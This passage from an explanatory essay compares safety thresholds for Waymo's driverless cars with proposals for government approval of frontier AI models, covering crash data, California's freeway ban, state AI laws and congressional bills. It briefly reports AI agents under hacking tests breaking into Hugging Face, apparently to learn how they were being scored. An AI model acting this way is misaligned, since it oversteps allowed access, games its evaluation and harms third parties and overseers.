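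Waymo's cars improve most on human drivers in situations where humans misjudge other people's movements. They were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They injured pedestrians in seven crashes, compared with an expected 93, and cyclists in nine, against 65. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of the expected 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

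#### The insurers' study

The best independent check comes from the IIHS, which car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the crash reports that companies had to file with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. These include minor scrapes that most drivers never report. The researchers therefore discarded duplicates and incidents on private land, then judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes on public roads met that standard.

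Sixty-four of the remaining crashes involved a Waymo driving itself, over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost exactly what Waymo found with a different method. The institute's study still depends on Waymo for the mileage and honest crash reports, although a company that hid a crash from NHTSA would be taking a large legal risk.

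Waymos ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them from behind 40 per cent less often. So in most of the rear-end crashes in Waymo's own count, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo. Cars with automatic emergency braking, by contrast, are hit from behind more often than cars without it.

Waymo's analysis found its largest crash reduction in San Francisco, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of only 35 per cent there, half the figure for Los Angeles or Phoenix. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. The institute counted all reportable crashes, including those that only damaged cars, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that cities may differ in which crashes reach police records. If many minor crashes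 in San Francisco go unrecorded, human drivers there look safer than they are. The pooled result is solid, but the figures for individual cities are not very reliable.

These findings cover Waymo only. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and the others don't publish it, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. A ban on human driving would push people into every company's driverless cars, including those with no published crash rate.

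### How many miles it takes to count deaths

Advocates of a ban mostly talk about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate, r, its chance of covering m miles without a death would be e^(−rm). This chance falls to 5 per cent when rm equals 3.0, which takes 250 million miles. A company whose fleet has driven that far without a death can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher than 1.2 per 100 million miles.

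Each death raises the requirement.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than 1.2 (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 |
| 1 | 395 |
| 2 | 525 |
| 3 | 646 |
| 5 | 876 |

Waymo has passed 250 million miles, but its cars have been in at least two fatal crashes, both in 2025, in which another vehicle ran into the Waymo. By this count it needs 525 million miles. It drove about 175 million in the year to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach 525 million around the end of 2027 if nobody else died. Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small.

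The 1.2 benchmark is crude because it includes rural highways and freeways, which are unlike the city streets where Waymo mostly drives. It is also a little unfair to a small fleet. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A fair benchmark would count vehicles in fatal crashes. This would give a higher human rate, so Waymo would need fewer miles to show that its cars are safer.

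Showing that driverless cars are slightly safer than human drivers takes far more driving than showing that they are much safer. If Waymo's cars really killed a fifth as many people per mile as human drivers, they would probably pass the test within 525 million miles. A car that was 20 per cent safer would need about 4.5 billion miles for an even chance of passing, and one that was 10 per cent safer about 20 billion. Bhargava and Berkey think that a 10 per cent difference in risk could make human driving wrong, but detecting a difference that small from deaths would take a fleet of Waymo's present size more than a century.

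Software also changes in the meantime. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman draws on about 30 years of work on self-driving safety and points out that any update or new city can make past results a poorer guide. Companies therefore have to rely partly on other evidence, such as simulation. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the test itself and used crashes from a single suburb.

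### What "safe enough" could mean

Most published comparisons measure driverless cars against the average human driver, and engineers call beating that average a positive risk balance. The standard is low because the average includes the drunk drivers involved in about 30 per cent of American road deaths. A sober driver who switched to a car that only equalled the average would be less safe than before. Without the drunk-driving crashes, the human rate would be roughly 0.84 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need to drive about 357 million miles without a death to show that it matched that rate.

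One alternative is to compare the machine with a sober driver who is watching the road. Waymo has built a model of such a driver for its simulations, one who is already looking at the hazard when it appears. Koopman objects that the model covers only what happens once the hazard is in view. A careful driver slows down near a playground before any child steps out, and a standard based on careful driving would require the same of a machine.

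A standard can also look at groups, and require that nobody's present risk goes up. This is the no-losers rule from the invented example.

| Machine must be at least as safe as | Main weakness | Evidence on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| The average driver | Includes drunk and reckless drivers | Met for injuries on city streets, not yet shown for deaths |
| A sober, attentive driver | Covers reactions, not caution | Company simulations |
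| A careful, competent driver | Nobody records such drivers' mileage | No direct comparison |
| What each group faces now | Depends on how narrowly one defines groups | Met for injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, unknown for road workers |

#### Koopman's case against relying on the total

Koopman asks readers to imagine that every American car became driverless tomorrow and annual deaths fell from 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have run a red light. Koopman expects that the public would reject the change even though it would save 30,000 lives a year. In a milder version, robotaxi passengers never die, but pedestrian deaths triple from the 7,522 recorded in 2022. Total deaths would be much lower, but the additional pedestrian deaths would be among people who could not afford a robotaxi.

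He calls such patterns risk hot spots. They may involve a vulnerable group, a broken traffic law or a particular flaw, such as driving into floodwater or stopping in front of a fire engine. A hot spot can matter even if nobody has died. He also thinks robotaxis should not be judged by who is to blame. If another car runs a red light and the robotaxi had time to stop but didn't, the robotaxi failed in his view, whatever a court would decide.

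The usual legal test, the absence of unreasonable risk, can miss a fleet that drives poorly overall, because regulators apply the test by finding a specific defect and ordering a repair. A fleet that drove like an average 18-year-old might have no identifiable defect, yet it would make the roads more dangerous if it replaced most drivers.

Koopman would therefore set a minimum on each of several measures, so that a good result on one could not make up for a bad result on another. A fleet would have to be no worse than comparable human drivers overall, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional, shift no substantial risk onto any group of road users, and obey traffic laws unless it had a good reason not to. It also could not make transport as a whole more dangerous, for example by drawing people off buses and trains.

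On that last point, Waymo answers that its service could increase crashes only if it raised total mileage by more than 80 per cent. That figure is wrong and understates Waymo's case. If Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18 per cent of the human rate, replacing one human-driven mile with a Waymo mile prevents enough injury crashes to offset about 4.6 extra Waymo miles. But Waymo's answer does not account for passengers who would otherwise have taken a train, for whom even a very safe car adds risk.

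Setting several minimums could keep a car that would halve road deaths off the road because it fails one of them. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation modelling study, which found that releasing slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Koopman agrees that nobody should wait for perfection, but he does not say how much extra risk to one group would count as substantial.

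The history of airbags supports a middle course of keeping a device that brings a large net gain while immediately changing it to address any concentrated risk. Waymo's record so far shows no sign of shifting risk onto people outside the car, since injury crashes fell by 93 per cent for pedestrians, 86 per cent for cyclists and 82 per cent for motorcyclists. The known concentration of risk is at highway construction sites.

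### What the public asks for

People want driverless cars to be much safer than the average driver. In a City, University of London survey reported by the North Dakota University System, only 18 per cent were comfortable with driverless cars as safe as the average driver. Sixty-one per cent wanted them to be much safer than the safest human driver, or never to cause a serious collision. Peng Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that people they surveyed in China would tolerate self-driving cars if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. On injuries, Waymo's 82 per cent reduction makes it 5.6 times as safe, so it would meet the Chinese respondents' standard but not the one most of the British respondents chose.

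Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, the association of American state highway safety officials, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths human drivers cause.

People hold driverless cars to a higher standard than human drivers, and part of that double standard is reasonable. Most people think they drive better than average, and many sober adults do, because drunk drivers lower the average. These adults would be less safe in a car that drove only as well as the average person. Passengers also give up control, and people generally accept more risk when they feel in charge of it. But it is unreasonable to demand a car that never causes a serious crash, because that would keep human drivers on the road indefinitely and many more people would die.

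Public fear of self-driving cars has changed less than the evidence about their safety. The American motoring organisation AAA found that 55 per cent of drivers were afraid of riding in one in 2022, 68 per cent in 2023, 66 per cent in 2024 and 61 per cent in 2025. The rise to 68 per cent came before the most notorious robotaxi crash, in October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The Cruise car ran over her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled to the side of the road.

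Cruise did not clearly tell the regulators about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. AAA's next survey showed no jump in national fear, but its question was about self-driving cars in general and would not detect lost trust in one company.

### Who sets the limit now

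In the United States, no single body decides how safe a driverless car must be. NHTSA sets standards for vehicle equipment, but no federal standard specifies how well a driverless car must drive. The agency collects crash reports and can seek a recall when it finds a defect. The company is the first to judge whether its cars are safe enough. Waymo, for example, writes what it calls a safety case, a structured argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and uses it to decide when to release new software. States then decide whether the cars may use their roads.

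The insurers' institute thinks this arrangement will not work for many more cars. Its researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, which they call unsustainable. Requiring every company to report its mileage would be a cheap remedy and would let the public check any company's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

California has gone further than most states in supervising driverless cars. Its DMV issues permits for testing and for public use, and can restrict them at short notice. On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into active highway construction zones. The department imposed restrictions, and Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to correct the fault. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that after service resumed, three Waymos entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101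 near Burlingame on 5 November. Another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco the next day, and a video of it spread widely.

The California DMV barred Waymo from all of the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the department acted because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, after the company had already taken corrective action once. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It then voluntarily stopped freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter, in *Waymo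 Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that the California halt was the second of its kind in the state in 2026.

Waymo's analysis excludes freeways, so the 82 per cent reduction is not evidence against the order. Even a good freeway average would not settle the matter, because a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one endangers road workers far more than it endangers other drivers. Road workers are also a small group who had no say in the risk. The department acted on this concentrated risk before anybody died, whereas NHTSA changed its airbag rules only after dozens of deaths. The department also let Waymo's service on ordinary streets continue.

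Barring Waymo from freeways may reduce safety, because some passengers will now make their freeway trips with a human driver, who may be more dangerous everywhere except at a construction site. Nobody can estimate the effect without freeway crash rates. The department says the bar will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, but the department has not published a standard for this, such as a number of work zones that the cars must pass through without error.

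Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. Courts already use nearly the same phrase to decide whether a person has driven carelessly, so Parliament chose a stricter comparison than the average driver. But the phrase describes behaviour, and no one has measured how often careful and competent drivers crash. The transport secretary will have to decide what evidence meets the standard, after consulting the industry, road users and road-safety groups. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. From then on, the company behind an authorised car, not the person sitting in it, will be responsible for how it drives.

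## Government approval of frontier AI models

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They are expensive to train, but a developer can then run any number of copies to write software, answer questions and operate computers. Each developer judges for itself when a new model is safe enough to release, as Waymo does with its driving software. No American statute requires developers to ask permission, but three bills introduced in Congress in late 2026 would let the government stop a release.

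Legislators worry about harms that are rare but could be very large. A terrorist might use a model to help make a biological weapon, or a model might do damage on its own before anyone could stop it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

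### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A capability threshold calls for extra safety measures once a model can do a specified thing, such as help a biology student make a known pathogen. A risk threshold limits the risk of harm directly, as the one-in-a-billion limit does for aircraft failures.

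A hypothetical calculation shows how a model's capability, its safeguards and the risk threshold connect. Suppose 100 people a year would try to make the pathogen, the model would give each of them a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding where they would otherwise fail, and the company's safeguards block 99 of every 100 requests for help. The expected number of extra attacks is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 a year, or one per century. If the risk threshold is one per 1,000 years, the safeguards would have to let through a tenth as many requests before the model could be released. If the company instead let anyone download the model, users could strip out the safeguards, and the expected number would rise to one a year even though the model's capability had not changed.

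The weak point is the guess that 100 people would try, a number nobody has good data on. With 5 people, the safeguarded model passes the test, and with 500 it exceeds the limit fifty times over. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set their capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They would use the amount of computing used in training only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, as the EU's AI Act does with a threshold of 10^25 operations.

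At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds above which they would consider severe risks intolerable. The pledge let them choose the kind of threshold, and most based theirs on capabilities. Anthropic's policy, for example, matches certain capabilities with certain safety measures. Outsiders can see from this when the company will require stronger safeguards, but not how much risk it will accept once they are in place.

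In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the others' best practices would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a capability level at which it would pause development. SaferAI wants stricter standards, and the scores depend on the criteria chosen, but anyone can check the frameworks for numerical limits.

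### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

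That definition specifies how severe a harm must be but not how likely a developer may let it become. Each developer must describe the thresholds it uses, and it can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework or making false statements about its risks, but a developer that follows a lax framework complies with the law.

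New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) reports that amendments in March limited the act's main duties to developers above the same revenue threshold. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law, signed in July, the strongest in the country. The Illinois law requires annual independent audits from 2028. Audits are an improvement because they can catch companies that break their commitments, but companies still write those commitments themselves.

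Legislators in California and New York have tried to go further and set a legal limit on risk. According to *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), a California committee's review, the state's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, agreeing that California could not wait for a catastrophe but wanting rules based on better evidence. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes the successor, SB 53, as following the "trust, but verify" approach of Newsom's expert group. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but later amendments removed it, leaving both states with disclosure duties and no legal limit on risk.

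### The bills in Congress

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated federal licensing in 2023, before the federal government turned against regulation and began opposing state laws. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

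For much of 2026, getting a federal AI law seemed to require giving up state ones. A June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the ban covered state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, in return for a duty of care on AI companies and a federal power to block models.

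*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills that had become the main contenders by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
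| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Release depends on federal approval | Yes |
| Approval needed before release | No | Yes | No separate licence, but models must meet the standards |
| Government can block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, comes closest to the way the FDA treats medicines, because it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it. In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

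The SAFE AI Act would go further by having evaluators test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin.

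The FRONTIER Act relies on disclosure and outside checking. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the July version, which provides for transparency reports for new models, incident reports, verifiers licensed by an under secretary of commerce, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The later revision dropped Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor.

All three bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the bills' chances. But a bill also needs the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

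### Who would run the approving office

Each bill would put the office in a department whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. The SAFE AI Act has the Commerce Secretary personally decide whether to block a model, and gives much of the rule-making to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's existing testing centre. The June draft would have had the secretary appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A president would have to persuade only one subordinate to release a model or to hold back a disfavoured company's model.

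The Commerce Department also exists to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear reactors and judged their safety until Congress broke it up in 1974, partly because of that dual role. A separate commission whose members serve fixed terms would be harder to direct, though not immune to presidential pressure, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's retreat from ALARA after a presidential order suggests.

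Courts could overrule the office, and since the airbag case they have required agencies to give reasons that fit the evidence. Judicial review would work better for developers than for the public, because a company that cannot sell its model can easily show injury, whereas someone who fears an approved model usually has to show that harm to them is imminent. States would provide the check on lax approvals. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling", so a state could still forbid a model that the federal government had approved.

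The bills would also have different effects if the office stopped working. If approval were compulsory, as in MONITOR, no new models could be released, whereas if the office could only block models, all of them could be. The vaccine committee's old recommendations stayed in force when it was paralysed, but there would be no earlier ruling on a new AI model. A deadline for each decision would limit the damage, and Congress would have to choose whether a missed deadline counts as approval or rejection.

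For now the White House is doing some of this work without a statute. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a Super Intelligence Force was created in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force has 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and Hashim and colleagues think that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. Such an arrangement can move quickly, but this president or the next can end it with equal speed.

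### The case for a public limit

Koessler and colleagues give reasons for setting a risk threshold before anyone tests a model. A company that decides how much risk is acceptable after seeing the results, with a release date approaching, can easily talk itself into accepting them. A limit set in advance also makes the company more likely to act on its own estimates and helps it spend money on the most serious dangers.

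These reasons support having a limit, whoever sets it. The argument for having government set it is legitimacy. Setting a limit requires deciding how to weigh harm against benefit, how much safety is worth paying for, and how cautious to be when estimates are poor. A developer profits from a release, while strangers who have no vote in the company bear most of the risk of a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues therefore call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds".

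A public limit would not help much if companies controlled the estimates. In the invented calculation, reducing the guess from 100 would-be attackers to 10 brings the model exactly to the limit, although the model itself is unchanged. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to make artificially low estimates. That incentive is the best argument for putting government evaluators inside the companies. It is also why Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold should inform decisions on AI but not yet settle them.

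### The case against a central regulator

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that frontier developers need oversight but doubts that one government agency should provide it. He draws on public choice economics, which studies regulators as people with their own incentives. He argues that the agency tends to defer to the companies because they know far more than any official.

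Ball is more worried about the other groups that would lobby the agency. Advanced AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, which are among the most powerful interests in American politics. A single regulator would give them one place to press for rules that protect their work, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review what an AI produces. Ball thinks legislatures should settle these conflicts openly. The danger is smaller if the agency may consider only catastrophic harm, because a lawyers' association has little to gain from a rule about pathogens. But agencies' remits tend to grow, and people who want a product blocked will lobby an agency that has the power to do it.

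Ball's practical objections have held up reasonably well. Government agencies adopt new technology slowly, and an AI regulator would need AI to do its job. Congress also gives agencies tasks without funding them. Ball's example is the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has bipartisan support and outdated computer systems. NHTSA's backlog and shrinking staff are signs of the same problem. Ball concedes more on expertise than many critics do, noting that the British and American AI safety institutes managed to hire able people.

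Ball proposes that the government license private bodies, which would compete to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified company would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. He expects such bodies to adapt faster and attract charitable funding, and he thinks companies would share sensitive information with them more readily.

Competition among private certifiers could favour the most lenient, because a developer choosing a certifier bears only part of the harm from lenient certification, whereas the buyer of most products suffers if they are bad. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, with the government overseeing the certifiers. But to enforce them, the government has to decide how much leniency is too much, which means setting a risk threshold. FRONTIER and MONITOR adopt the idea of licensed private checkers but leave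 the government with the power to block.

In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described a requirement for testing, public findings, independent evaluation and strong security. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. So far the bills have moved away from what Anthropic proposed, which is some evidence against industry capture, though whatever Congress passes will be better evidence.

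### What 166 experts wanted

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 how much they agreed with 98 statements. They invited 379 people, most from an OECD network of AI specialists in government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted limits that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce, and public announcements from companies when a model crosses one. Many worried about conflicts of interest and the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk.

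Participants agreed less when the questions became more specific. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold or on what a company should do after crossing one, apart from reporting it. Only 116 people finished the survey. It had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, so people who doubted them had to say so in the comment boxes. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

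The decision is also hard to share, even when people agree that it should be shared. A panel of companies, officials, academics and citizens' groups needs a rule for settling disputes, and whoever appoints the panel can change its views, as Kennedy did with the vaccine committee. Under the bills, companies and verifiers would instead do much of the assessment, officials would make the final decision, and states could add stricter rules.

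### A common number

None of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, contains a figure for acceptable risk. *Bounding the Black Box* called in 2026 for public deliberation on failure rates and proposed that a public authority set the acceptable rate and the range of situations it covers. Testers would then estimate from samples whether a system stays below that rate.

The same calculation applies to Waymo's miles without a death. Three million randomly drawn trials without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. This method suits a system that reads X-rays or approves loans, because the cases it handles resemble the test cases. A determined attacker on a frontier model does not choose requests at random and may try thousands of wordings until one works, so the method suits these models badly.

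A common limit would also have to account for the number of models. If ten developers each had five models in use, each exactly at a limit of one attack per 1,000 years, the combined rate would be one attack every 20 years. An AI regulator could set a total and divide it among the models, as British regulators did for Concorde, but new entrants would then shrink everyone's share, and established companies might use that as an argument for keeping them out.

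### What differs from vaccines and cars

NHTSA could count airbag deaths, and Waymo has hundreds of millions of miles on record, but a regulator of AI catastrophes can count only the time that has passed without one. ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, and four years without a catastrophe rule out, at the same 95 per cent confidence, only a rate higher than one every 16 months. The record is even weaker evidence about current models, because most of those years involved much less capable ones. Near misses such as the Hugging Face attack therefore matter more as evidence than minor car crashes do, and incident reporting may be the most useful requirement in the state laws.

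The risk also extends to people who don't use the models. Someone who has never opened a chatbot could die in an epidemic that a model helped to start, possibly in a country with no say in American approvals. Mill's harm principle therefore applies more easily here than it does to seat belts. The legal duty would fall on a few companies, as the airbag rule did, so nobody would have to accept an injection or ask for an exemption. The public would face higher prices and later access.

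That cost is hard to weigh against the danger. With airbags, a regulator can subtract the deaths they cause from the lives they save. Most of what a frontier model offers is faster work, cheaper software and new research. Some of the research may save lives, but nobody can say how many before the model is in use. A regulator therefore cannot test for net gain and has to cap the risk instead. How high to set the cap depends on how much danger people will accept for these gains. Transformer, the newsletter that Hashim edits, published a poll in December in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI. That suggests they would choose a low cap, but the poll question was about speed, so it doesn't show how low, or whether they would trust the Commerce Department to apply it.
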